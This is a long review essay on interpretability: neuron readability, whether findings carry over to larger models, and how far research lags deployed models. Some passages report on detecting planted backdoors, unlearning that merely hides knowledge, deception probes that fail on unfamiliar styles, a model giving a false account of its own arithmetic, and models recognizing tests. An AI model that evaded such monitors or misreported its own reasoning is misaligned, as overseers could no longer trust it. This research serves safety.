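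inneratom-ai points out that this result comes from one model, and that the 92.2% leaves out an expert that is always active. The test covered the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the model had already chosen for each token, and kept 320 of them. inneratom-ai repeated it on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needs if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% in Tigges and colleagues' test. The Gemma 3 models are dense, meaning that they use all their neurons on every token, so they start without the selection that a mixture of experts makes.

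Tigges and colleagues then studied what each neuron does in a circuit by tracing which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later ones use its output. They grouped the results into modes, each of which is one kind of computation. Most neurons have one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

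This changes the question from what a neuron's inputs have in common to what the network does with them. Texts on different subjects can belong to one mode if the same parts of the network process them in the same way. That standard is sensible for explaining a computation, but it is more lenient than the one OpenAI used in 2023.

For the last set of tests, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, and a separate model had to use them:

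- For detection, the judge model predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- For simulation, the researchers replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that removing the neuron causes, measured against the most that could be recovered.
- For synthesis, the model wrote new text from the description. The text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

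The detection test is the easiest to pass. Random text seldom mentions ships, so the explanation "names of ships" would score well even for a neuron that responds only to the Titanic. Gao and colleagues had described the same fault in 2024, with the feature for "don't stop" that seemed to mean "stop". Simulation is more demanding, since a false prediction for "Carpathia" would lower the score. It also measures an effect on the model itself. But it covers only strong activations, so the 73% is a share of the restorable damage, not of all the neuron's behaviour.

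Tigges and colleagues also include random directions as a baseline for their circuits. This is the right comparison, because a random blend of neurons might also have few modes and a plausible description. In 2017 Bau and colleagues showed in AlexNet that such blends matched far fewer concepts than the original neurons. But the detection and simulation figures above cover only neurons, so they don't measure how much better neurons do than other directions.

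### What a neuron adds

Two studies from Anthropic, done partly in its fellowship programme, followed on 23 November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) focused more on what a neuron adds to the residual stream than on what activates it. Each neuron always adds a multiple of the same direction, and they used the J-lens to translate these directions into words.

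One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but its output promotes the word "John" in both cases. Transluce's description of the neuron doesn't mention John, because it is based only on the inputs.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still do different things at different times, for example through its two poles. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning in most of the other layers they moved it to. This helps with tracing computations, since many earlier researchers had trained a separate dictionary for each layer.

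They also tested a common objection, that a model spreads each fact over many neurons. They found that it does, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had also performed worse than trained probes in 2025. Neurons need no labels or training, so a developer could use them as soon as a new problem appeared. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

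The more distinctive results came from comparing each neuron before and after further training. Shone and Dunlap used this to find hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, that other researchers had deliberately put in models. They also examined "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, though a developer who relied on the model's wrong answers would have believed it was gone.

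### Agents in place of readers

Cammarata and Tigges rely on AI agents for work that people could never finish. Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments with crowd workers cost about $3.50 per unit, and at that rate, covering the neurons of Qwen3-32B would cost nearly $6 million. Besides reading examples, an agent can propose a description, write a text to test it, and revise the description if the neuron stays inactive. For some of their tasks, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent choose neurons based on descriptions, example passages and J-lens readings.

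The agents' tools also introduce errors. Cammarata found that one of his tools had reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. This made the neuron look messier than it was. An agent that always finds a tidy summary would make neurons look simpler than they are, and that error would be harder to notice.

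Accurate descriptions can also be insufficient to tell features apart. Researchers writing in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, collected ten groups of learned features. The features in each group had similar standard descriptions, but only one could steer the model's answer to a given prompt. For example, when a model was asked for the colour of a sapphire, three active features all looked as if they might mean "blue". To distinguish them, an interpreter had to examine what activated each one and what it affected later. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates, varying the information it received.

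### Objections and replies

An OpenAI employee predicted that people would remember Cammarata's essay as a major moment in scientific history, but the essay also caused considerable irritation. According to a comment quoted in *I Can See Everything*, interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calmer than other people in AI and thought the work was fine.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata in effect answers that the exact definition matters little. He would treat a neuron with two or three related meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and thinks why those meanings share a neuron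 matters more than how many there are. This is a fair description of how networks learn, but it is less helpful to an auditor, who needs to know which of the meanings is active.

Nanda also worries that researchers could understand something about every neuron and still be unable to guarantee that their understanding was complete. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with one for socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons form more than a trillion pairs, too many to check one by one. Cammarata expects understanding to become easier as it accumulates, as in a crossword, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what the field needs.

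The case against superposition is also narrower than the essay's title suggests. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, polysemantic neurons are only one possible sign of superposition. In Qwen3-32B, each layer has 25,600 neurons that all write to a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions. Their directions can't all be at right angles, so their outputs overlap even if each neuron represents only one feature. Most of the large SAEs of 2024 were trained on the residual stream, which such neurons wouldn't make any easier to read directly.

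Another objection concerns the text on which researchers test neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one original purpose of the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that holds on ordinary text may fail in those situations, as Google DeepMind's SAEs did on unusual prompts. In the same post, testingthewaters regrets that nobody outside the big laboratories can tell whether the results apply to models with unpublished designs, but thinks it reasonable to expect that some do.

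Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK, and its business of understanding, auditing and editing models is worth more if models are readable. But the essay also undercuts the company's earlier work. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, had presented sparse autoencoders as a breakthrough in resolving superposition.

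## Whether larger models are easier to interpret

Cammarata's audits suggested that most neurons are readable even in a model with 32 billion parameters. His former colleague Chris Olah had conjectured years earlier that networks would become easier to read as they became more capable. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah called the description "pretty accurate".

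Olah thought models would become harder to interpret as they grew more powerful, then easier, then harder again. A very simple model, such as a linear regression, is easy to read. Somewhat larger models are messy because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused substitutes. More powerful models can form clearer concepts, and Olah expected this to continue until around human-level performance. After that, he expected models to use concepts that are still clear but increasingly alien, which people could learn only with more and more effort.

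His example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet. InceptionV1 is more capable but has only about a ninth as many parameters, so the conjecture is about capability rather than size. Size is a reasonable proxy for capability within a series of similar models, where the larger ones are usually more capable. The evidence for his example is mixed. InceptionV1 detected more concepts than AlexNet in Network Dissection, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no newer vision model easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

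The claim that larger models are easier to interpret could mean that their internal representations are cleaner, that methods developed on small models work unchanged on large ones, or that a more capable AI is a better interpreter. One of these can be true while another is false. Daniel Filan, commenting on the post, objected that clear concepts may still be hard to recover. People have concepts that other people easily understand, but neuroscientists can't work them out in detail from the brain's wiring.

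The best evidence comes from studies that apply one method to several sizes of the same model. Even these studies need careful reading, because a larger model has wider activations and does better on most tasks, and either difference can raise an interpretability score without making the model easier to interpret.

### Neurons in seven Pythia models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes for more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French, but allowed each probe to use only k neurons from one MLP layer, lowering k from 256 to 1. If one neuron does nearly as well as 256, the model may have a neuron dedicated to that feature.

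The score they used, F1, combines precision P, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, with recall R, the share of real cases it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A neuron that is active on all French texts and an equal number of non-French texts has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but this varied a lot between features. As models grew, representations of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated in single neurons, while those of parts of speech and compound words, such as "social security", barely changed. For some very simple properties of text, the smallest models had the most concentrated representations.

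Some features also seem to split as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. Each new neuron has a clearer meaning, but a probe for capitals now needs several of them, so the score gets worse.

Larger models also have more neurons that could match a feature by luck, which works in the opposite direction. The 70-million-parameter model has about 12,000 neurons and the 6.9-billion-parameter model about 524,000, and the researchers reported the best layer for each model. Suppose each neuron has a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching a given feature by luck. The small model would then have about a 22% chance of containing a match, and the large one would almost certainly contain one, even if its neurons were on average no more specific to single features.

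A neuron can match one feature well and still respond to others. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that almost perfectly distinguished a compound word from other phrases containing one of its parts. When they looked at more text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases.

They also tested how much single neurons matter. Setting a neuron for French to zero raised loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A neuron in the larger model may be just as easy to label, but it contributes much less to how the model processes French.

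### Truth in Llama 2

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark provide the strongest evidence for cleaner representations in larger models. They gave Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates true statements from false ones.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true statements from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, a single direction separated true from false for both.

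Probes also generalized better to new subjects in the larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Wider activations don't obviously explain success on such a different subject, although they can make the training examples easier to separate.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes detected likely text instead of truth. They trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely words in text that makes no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance at telling true from false on some statements with "not", where the likely ending is often false, as in "The city of Paris is not in France". The truth probes were therefore detecting something more than likelihood.

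To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers added them to the activations on false statements. They measured how far this moved the model towards its usual answer for true ones:

effect = change caused by the direction / normal gap between true and false statements

Suppose that the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages −0.6 on false statements and 0.6 on true ones, a gap of 1.2. An intervention that raises the average on false statements to 0.3 closes 0.9 of that gap, so its effect is 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75.

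The results depended on how the researchers found the direction. When they used logistic regression on number comparisons, the effect on Spanish translations was 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.54 in the 70-billion-parameter one. But when they took the difference between the averages for true and false statements about cities, including negated ones, the effect was 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.81 in the larger. So the smaller model also had a direction that worked well, though some methods failed to find it. An imperfect method may be more likely to work on the larger model, which is an advantage, but a smaller one than the logistic regression results suggest.

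The researchers chose statements that the models very probably understood, which limits the effect of differences in knowledge. They couldn't separate truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed, and they tested no other model family.

### Thresholds and ceilings in newer probe studies

Other studies suggest that probes improve up to some model size and then stop improving. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether a probe could recover a pairing set up earlier in the prompt. Accuracy was near chance in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. It was much higher in models with at least 1 billion parameters, but varied little with size, from 0.65 to 0.71. The probe may have failed on the smallest models because they don't keep track of the pairing.

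Deeper models can also gain an unfair advantage because researchers have more layers to choose from. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) studies what models represent about the letters in words. To avoid this advantage, the researchers probed twelve evenly spaced layers in every model and chose the best layer using different words from those in the test. Choosing the layer on the test words instead would have raised accuracy by at most 0.019, and deeper models didn't consistently benefit more. The choice of layer therefore doesn't explain the growth with model size that they report.

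The same probe setup seems to work well across model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that the best layer for detecting truth was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made almost no difference on average across 13 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3 series, so larger models apparently don't need more complicated probes for this task.

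The results for deception are less encouraging. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Some prompts told the model to answer honestly and others told it to lie. On a ranking scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the probes scored at least 0.998 at every size, which left almost no room for scores to improve with size.

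The near-perfect scores may also measure the wrong thing. In 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the right answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored just as well on these, so they seem to detect the instruction, or perhaps an intention to lie, rather than whether the model actually lied.

When the models answered in unfamiliar styles, such as pirate speech, probes on the 27-billion-parameter model fell to chance, and larger models seemed more vulnerable than smaller ones. But after Kumar added four styles to the training data, probes scored 0.979 on four other styles in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Larger models had seemed more vulnerable because the original training data covered too few styles.

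Probes didn't carry over better between kinds of deception in larger models, as they had between subjects in Llama 2. On answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, a probe trained on role-play scored 0.797 in the smallest model, 0.854 in the next, and 0.433 and 0.222 in the two largest. The last two scores mean that the probe usually ranked the examples the wrong way round. Using a layer suited to the new examples didn't help in those models. But if the probes mostly detect features of each dataset's prompts, this decline may have little to do with how the models represent deception.

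### Steering gets weaker in one series and stronger in another

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that steering vectors had less effect on larger models. For a model with x billion parameters, the researchers estimated the greatest effect as

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

This gives about 0.21 for 7 billion parameters, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. The curve fits three models using three adjustable constants, so its close fit is weak evidence about other sizes. The researchers suspect that the additional computation in a larger model outweighs the vector's effect. Larger models may instead need a stronger vector, in which case the method still works but its settings don't transfer.

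*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite trend in Pythia. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in the model with 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 in the one with 6.9 billion. The researchers counted a concept as steerable if it passed a threshold on a score that predicts steering success, so a different threshold might change the count. The average effect of steering, which is more direct evidence, also grew about 3.4-fold. Both measures levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

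The two results needn't conflict, because they concern different behaviours and mostly different model sizes. A very small model may lack the concept that a researcher wants to strengthen, while a large one may have more ways to counteract the change. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which effectiveness varied nonlinearly with size. A vector's success on a small model therefore poorly predicts how strongly it will affect a larger one.

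### The same circuit with different parts

A circuit is harder to transfer than a probe because researchers have to explain how several parts work together. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and followed them through training. They used four simple tasks, including the choice between "Mary" and "John" that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small.

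For each model, the researchers estimated the importance of every connection, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the activations outside it. All but the weakest model ended training with about the same performance on each task, so better performance in the larger models can't explain most of the similarities or differences between the circuits.

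On the names task, the Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used much the same method as GPT-2 small, ending with name movers that copied the right name to the output. Only the 160-million model didn't use duplicate-token heads. The Pythia models also had heads that helped by lowering the score of the repeated name, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 small lowered the score of the right answer.

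The heads responsible can change during training, even within one model. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, when other heads took over. A description of the model's method remained accurate, but a list of the heads responsible would have gone out of date.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of parts in the circuit was 0.9 for predicting a later year, 0.72 for the names task and for subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. All four correlations are positive, but with only six model sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual 5% test, and only the one for predicting a later year does.

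Tigges and colleagues chose a fast method that doesn't need more runs for larger models, but they still left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because of the compute required. They also warn that models may solve harder tasks, which small models can't do at all, in more varied ways. Most of the behaviours that make frontier models worth studying involve such tasks.

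### Planning adds more to explain

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied an ability that appears only as models grow. They gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", but to write "an" rather than "a", the model has to anticipate the word "accountant".

Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Performance improved in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In a similar task, the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", which suggests that their problem wasn't a lack of knowledge.

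Using transcoders, the researchers found that features for the planned word, such as "accountant", were active before the model wrote the article. When they set these features to zero, models did worse on cases that needed "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, it did much better, while multiplying random features didn't help. The planning features worked largely through other features that promote "a" or "an". The model might still be treating "an accountant" as one long word, but the researchers also found planning in the choice between "is" and "are" before a number, where that explanation is much less plausible.

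The larger model's features were readable, but there was more to explain. The short rule "always write 'a'" describes what the two smallest models do on this task. An explanation of the 14-billion-parameter model has to cover how it chooses the noun, how the noun affects the article, and when this process fails. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, far fewer planning features were active when the model wrongly wrote "a" than when it correctly wrote "an".

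Hanna and Ameisen distinguish planning a word from preparing the text that leads up to it. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rhymed about 60% of the time when writing couplets. Changing its rhyme features made it use a different rhyme in about 40% of cases, so it had some information about the rhyme in advance. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. Claude 3.5 Haiku had written lines that led naturally to a planned word, so some production models probably contain mechanisms that the small Qwen3 models lack.

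The method transferred from one Qwen3 size to the next, up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers could test the 32-billion-parameter model's answers but not trace its circuits, because they had no transcoders for it. They note that circuits for multi-step questions in Gemma 2 2B look similar to those in Claude, which suggests that some explanations carry over between model families. Larger models still take more resources to interpret, since Gao and colleagues had found that they need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

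### More capable interpreters

Hubinger added to Olah's idea by suggesting that readability falls beyond human level only if the interpreter is a person, and that a person working with powerful AI might keep up with the model. The AI agents that described neurons in 2026 are a step in that direction, but the higher share of readable neurons reported for GPT-2 XL doesn't show how much they contributed, because the standard had changed too. To measure the interpreter's contribution, researchers have to keep the model, neurons and scoring the same and change only the AI that writes the descriptions.

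A model might even be able to describe its own internal states. Mint reports that researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time, and watched its layers while it wrote the numbers. The researchers read the internal states themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have described them.

A direct test would add a steering vector for a known concept in some trials and nothing in others, then ask the model whether it noticed anything unusual. If it reports something in 30 of 100 trials with a vector and 25 of 100 without one, most of its successes may be guesses. The researchers would also have to check that the vector hadn't merely made the model more likely to mention the concept. These controls matter because a model's account of itself can be plausible but wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 in a sum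 it had worked out differently.

### How far each claim holds

The claim that methods transfer to larger models has the broadest support. Linear probes worked on Llama 2 up to 70 billion parameters and on Gemma 3 up to 27 billion. Researchers found much the same circuit in Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters and traced planning in Qwen3 up to 14 billion. But steering strengths, training data and dictionary sizes may all need adjusting, and the more detailed methods soon become expensive as models grow.

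The evidence that larger models have cleaner representations is narrower. In Llama 2, representations of simple facts become convincingly cleaner between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The same happens for some features in Pythia up to 6.9 billion, though part of that improvement may come from having more neurons to choose from. The deception probes on Gemma 3 show no such trend. None of these studies tests whether models' concepts eventually become alien to people, since the researchers looked for properties that people had already named.

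The case for AI as a better interpreter rests mainly on agents' work with neurons in models such as GPT-2 XL and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That work shows that AI can make interpretation much faster and cheaper, but not that interpreters improve quickly enough to offset the growing complexity of the models they explain.

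## How far the models studied lagged behind the models deployed

Interpretability research is of limited use to developers if it only covers models that nobody uses any more. A common complaint is that it trails deployed AI by several model generations. Lee noted in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (May 2024) that many earlier researchers had worked on models like GPT-2, which are too small for real-world applications.

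The table gives the delay, to the nearest month, between a model's release and the study's publication. The last column lists a model that was at or near the top on the day of publication, since rankings differ between tests. Google DeepMind never released Chinchilla, so the table uses the date it was announced.

| Study | Kind of work | Model studied | Model released | Study published | Delay (months) | A top model at the time |
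|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | explanation | GPT-2 small | Feb 2019 | Nov 2022 | 45 | GPT-3 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | explanation | Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | Jul 2023 | 16 | GPT-4 |
| Turner and colleagues | steering | GPT-2 XL | Nov 2019 | Aug 2023 | 45 | GPT-4 |
| Marks and Tegmark | probes, steering | Llama 2 70B | Jul 2023 | Oct 2023 | 3 | GPT-4 |
| Templeton and colleagues | features | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mar 2024 | May 2024 | 3 | GPT-4o |
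| Gao and colleagues | features | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Jun 2024 | 15 | GPT-4o |
| Lindsey and colleagues | explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Oct 2024 | Mar 2025 | 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Anthropic's system card | features, steering | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | Sep 2025 | 0 | GPT-5 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | features | Gemma 3 | Mar 2025 | Dec 2025 | 9 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Cammarata | neurons | Qwen3-32B | Apr 2025 | Oct 2026 | 18 | Claude Fable 5.1 |

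### Two rows worked through

OpenAI released GPT-2 small in February 2019, and Wang and colleagues published the circuit they found in it for choosing between "Mary" and "John" in November 2022, 45 months later. By then customers had been using GPT-3 for more than two years. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as GPT-2 small's 117 million. This is the only row in the table where the sizes of both models are public.

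The row for Claude 3 Sonnet shows a much shorter delay, only 11 weeks, but measured by capability, Sonnet was at least 14 months behind when Anthropic published its features. It was the middle model of its family, and Lee put it in the same class as GPT-3.5. The Epoch Capabilities Index supports that classification. Epoch AI's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives a score of 118 to Haiku, the smallest model in the family, and 119 to what is almost certainly Sonnet. GPT-4 had been above that level since March 2023.

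OpenAI studied an older but more capable model than Anthropic did. Its study of GPT-4 appeared 15 months after the model's release, which seems a far longer delay than Anthropic's, but GPT-4 had led the index until about three months before the study.

### What the measures miss

A release date doesn't show how capable a model was compared with its contemporaries, as Sonnet's case illustrates. Size and training compute can mislead too. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about an eighth of its figure for Grok 4, but GPT-5 scores higher on the index, at 150.0 to Grok 4's 147.1.

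Epoch AI's index leaves out models from before 2023, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and Chinchilla, and any model with fewer than four benchmark scores. Epoch AI staff say that it covers smaller models less completely, and outside researchers mostly study those models. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, has no score. A higher score means that a model does better on tests, not that it is harder to interpret.

The same gap in points can also represent different numbers of months, depending on how fast scores were rising. The top score rose by about 14 points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so a 10-point gap represented eight or nine months of progress. According to Epoch AI, progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, so the same gap would have represented about 16 months before then. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3 points below GPT-5, which is less than three months of progress at the recent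 rate, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

### Whether the delay was several generations

Nobody has defined how long a generation of models is. One measure is the time between major versions. OpenAI took 33 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 29 more to get to GPT-5. Another is the time until a new model takes the lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The five-month delay for Claude 3.5 Haiku is about a sixth of a generation by the first measure and about three generations by the second. The first seems closer to what people mean by "generation", and by that measure it is a strong claim that the models studied lagged by "several" generations.

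Research on probes and steering vectors did not have to lag far behind deployed models. Hewitt and Manning found syntax trees in BERT less than a year after Google released it. In 2023, when GPT-4 was already on sale, Turner and colleagues steered a model from 2019, but the method didn't require an old model, since Marks and Tegmark studied Llama 2 70B within three months of its release that same year. In 2025 Anthropic subtracted steering vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. Researchers outside the AI companies still have to wait months for an open model as capable as the closed ones.

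Feature extraction started late but caught up quickly. In October 2023 the best-known example used a one-layer network that Anthropic had built for the purpose. By September 2025 the models Anthropic studied this way no longer lagged behind the ones it deployed. The lag has also shortened for some open models. Neuronpedia, for example, listed autoencoders for Gemma 4 within six weeks of the model's release in April 2026.

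Model size is no longer a firm barrier to interpretability research. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a sparse autoencoder for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire used the autoencoder's features to steer the model's written reasoning as it was generated. However, the company recorded activations at only one layer, for 3 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for its GPT-4 autoencoder. Goodfire reports no reconstruction error, so readers can't tell how much of that layer's activity the features account for.

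Recent work on neurons hasn't always used recent models. Cammarata's main audit used an 18-month-old model, although he also reported similar results on Kimi K3, then three months old. Llama 3.1 8B was 28 months old when Shone and Dunlap published their study of its neurons.

The complaint holds up best for explanations of how a model computes its answers. Anthropic applied attribution graphs to a production model within five months of its release, but they gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. A month later, Amodei wrote that researchers had found a small number of circuits by hand and that he expected a model to contain millions. If keeping pace means explaining most of what a model does, researchers haven't caught up with any language model in the table. In November 2026, GPT-2 small was almost eight years old, and researchers had explained only a few narrow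 behaviours in it. By then OpenAI had released several newer generations, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

AI Frontiers doubts that this delay can ever end. It argues that people can't explain how they make their own decisions, and that it is only an assumption that an AI's reasoning consists of processes a person could understand. The assumption seems to be true at least some of the time, as with the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but how often is unknown.

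### Why the delay arose

Restricted access explains only part of the lag. Wang and colleagues couldn't look inside GPT-3, but they chose GPT-2 small even though the much larger GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were public by then. OpenAI had full access to GPT-4 but took 15 months after its release to publish interpretability work on it, partly because the method wasn't ready when the model came out.

Computation is a more serious obstacle, and much of the difficulty is engineering. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train a useful autoencoder for a small model, while a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. At 100 tokens per second, recording activations for 3 billion tokens would take 347 days. Software built for serving chatbots is much faster, but it strings together tokens from unrelated requests and cuts long prompts into chunks, so Goodfire had to add a program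 that matches each activation to its source text.

The model was also split across eight chips, so copying activations from all of them at the wrong moment would have produced fragments or duplicates. Goodfire copied the residual stream just after the chips' results had been combined. Each eight-chip machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines could finish in six hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes. A well-funded company can now do this overnight, though repeating it for every layer would still be expensive.

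Human labour is harder to speed up. In 2025 the organisations that worked mainly on interpretability for AI safety had very roughly 120 full-time staff, about a third of them at Anthropic. That count excludes many academics and the teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The wider field of technical AI safety grew by about 21% a year from 2010 to 2025, doubling every four years or slightly less, while frontier training compute doubled about every five months. The comparison is crude, because one researcher can now do much more than in 2010, but hiring alone won't close the gap.

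Every frontier lab now at least has a team working out what its own AI is doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Better tools also save labour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues built a pipeline that traces circuits directly through a model's neurons, so researchers don't have to train a transcoder for each new model first.

Some of the delay was deliberate and sensible. Goodfire points out that Anthropic chose its one-layer model to develop basic techniques. A researcher can repeat an experiment on such a model dozens of times a day, and a new method is easier to check on a model with a known circuit, such as GPT-2 small.

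This argument for small models has weakened. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recommends choosing problems that researchers can study empirically on today's models, and thinks there are many more such problems than a year earlier because the models have improved. Some behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as a model recognizing that it is being tested, hardly exist in a model like GPT-2, so researchers have to study them in newer models.

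### Whether a delay matters

The lag does little harm if findings carry over to later models. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in a two-layer model in 2021, and a year later researchers identified them in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL with a vector from a single pair of prompts, and two years later the same basic method worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

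But studying an old model can also mislead researchers. If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, they spent years on a problem that looked worse than it was, partly because the network they studied had an outdated design.

A more general worry is that training methods have changed, while most of the evidence for transfer comes from models trained mainly to predict text. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Goodfire lists multi-step reasoning and the use of outside tools among the things that make current models harder to work with. A study of GPT-2 can't show how a model follows a plan over thousands of words, or what determines whether it relies on a tool's result.

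Further training can also change what the parts of a network do, as it did in AlexNet. Neuronpedia lists separate autoencoders for a version of Llama that was trained to reason like DeepSeek's R1. Their makers evidently thought it worth training new ones, though that doesn't show how badly the ones for the original Llama would have done.

Outsiders may find it hard to study the effects of extensive reinforcement learning. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, the host says that no open-weight model has had as much of it as the frontier models. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, replies that the difference has narrowed considerably. He says Goodfire has reproduced one of its methods, which looks for features that training data would strengthen, on models as large as Kimi K3. He considers interpretability's reputation as a science of toy models out of date, though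 he has a commercial interest in that view.

How much a delay matters therefore depends on what the finding is for. Researchers can study how transformers copy text using a model from 2019. Finding faults in a model that millions of people use can still be useful a few months after its release, even if a competitor has a better model by then. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs results on that model, or a near-final version of it, before the release date. Anthropic met that deadline with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by concentrating on one question, whether the model behaved well only because it recognized the tests.
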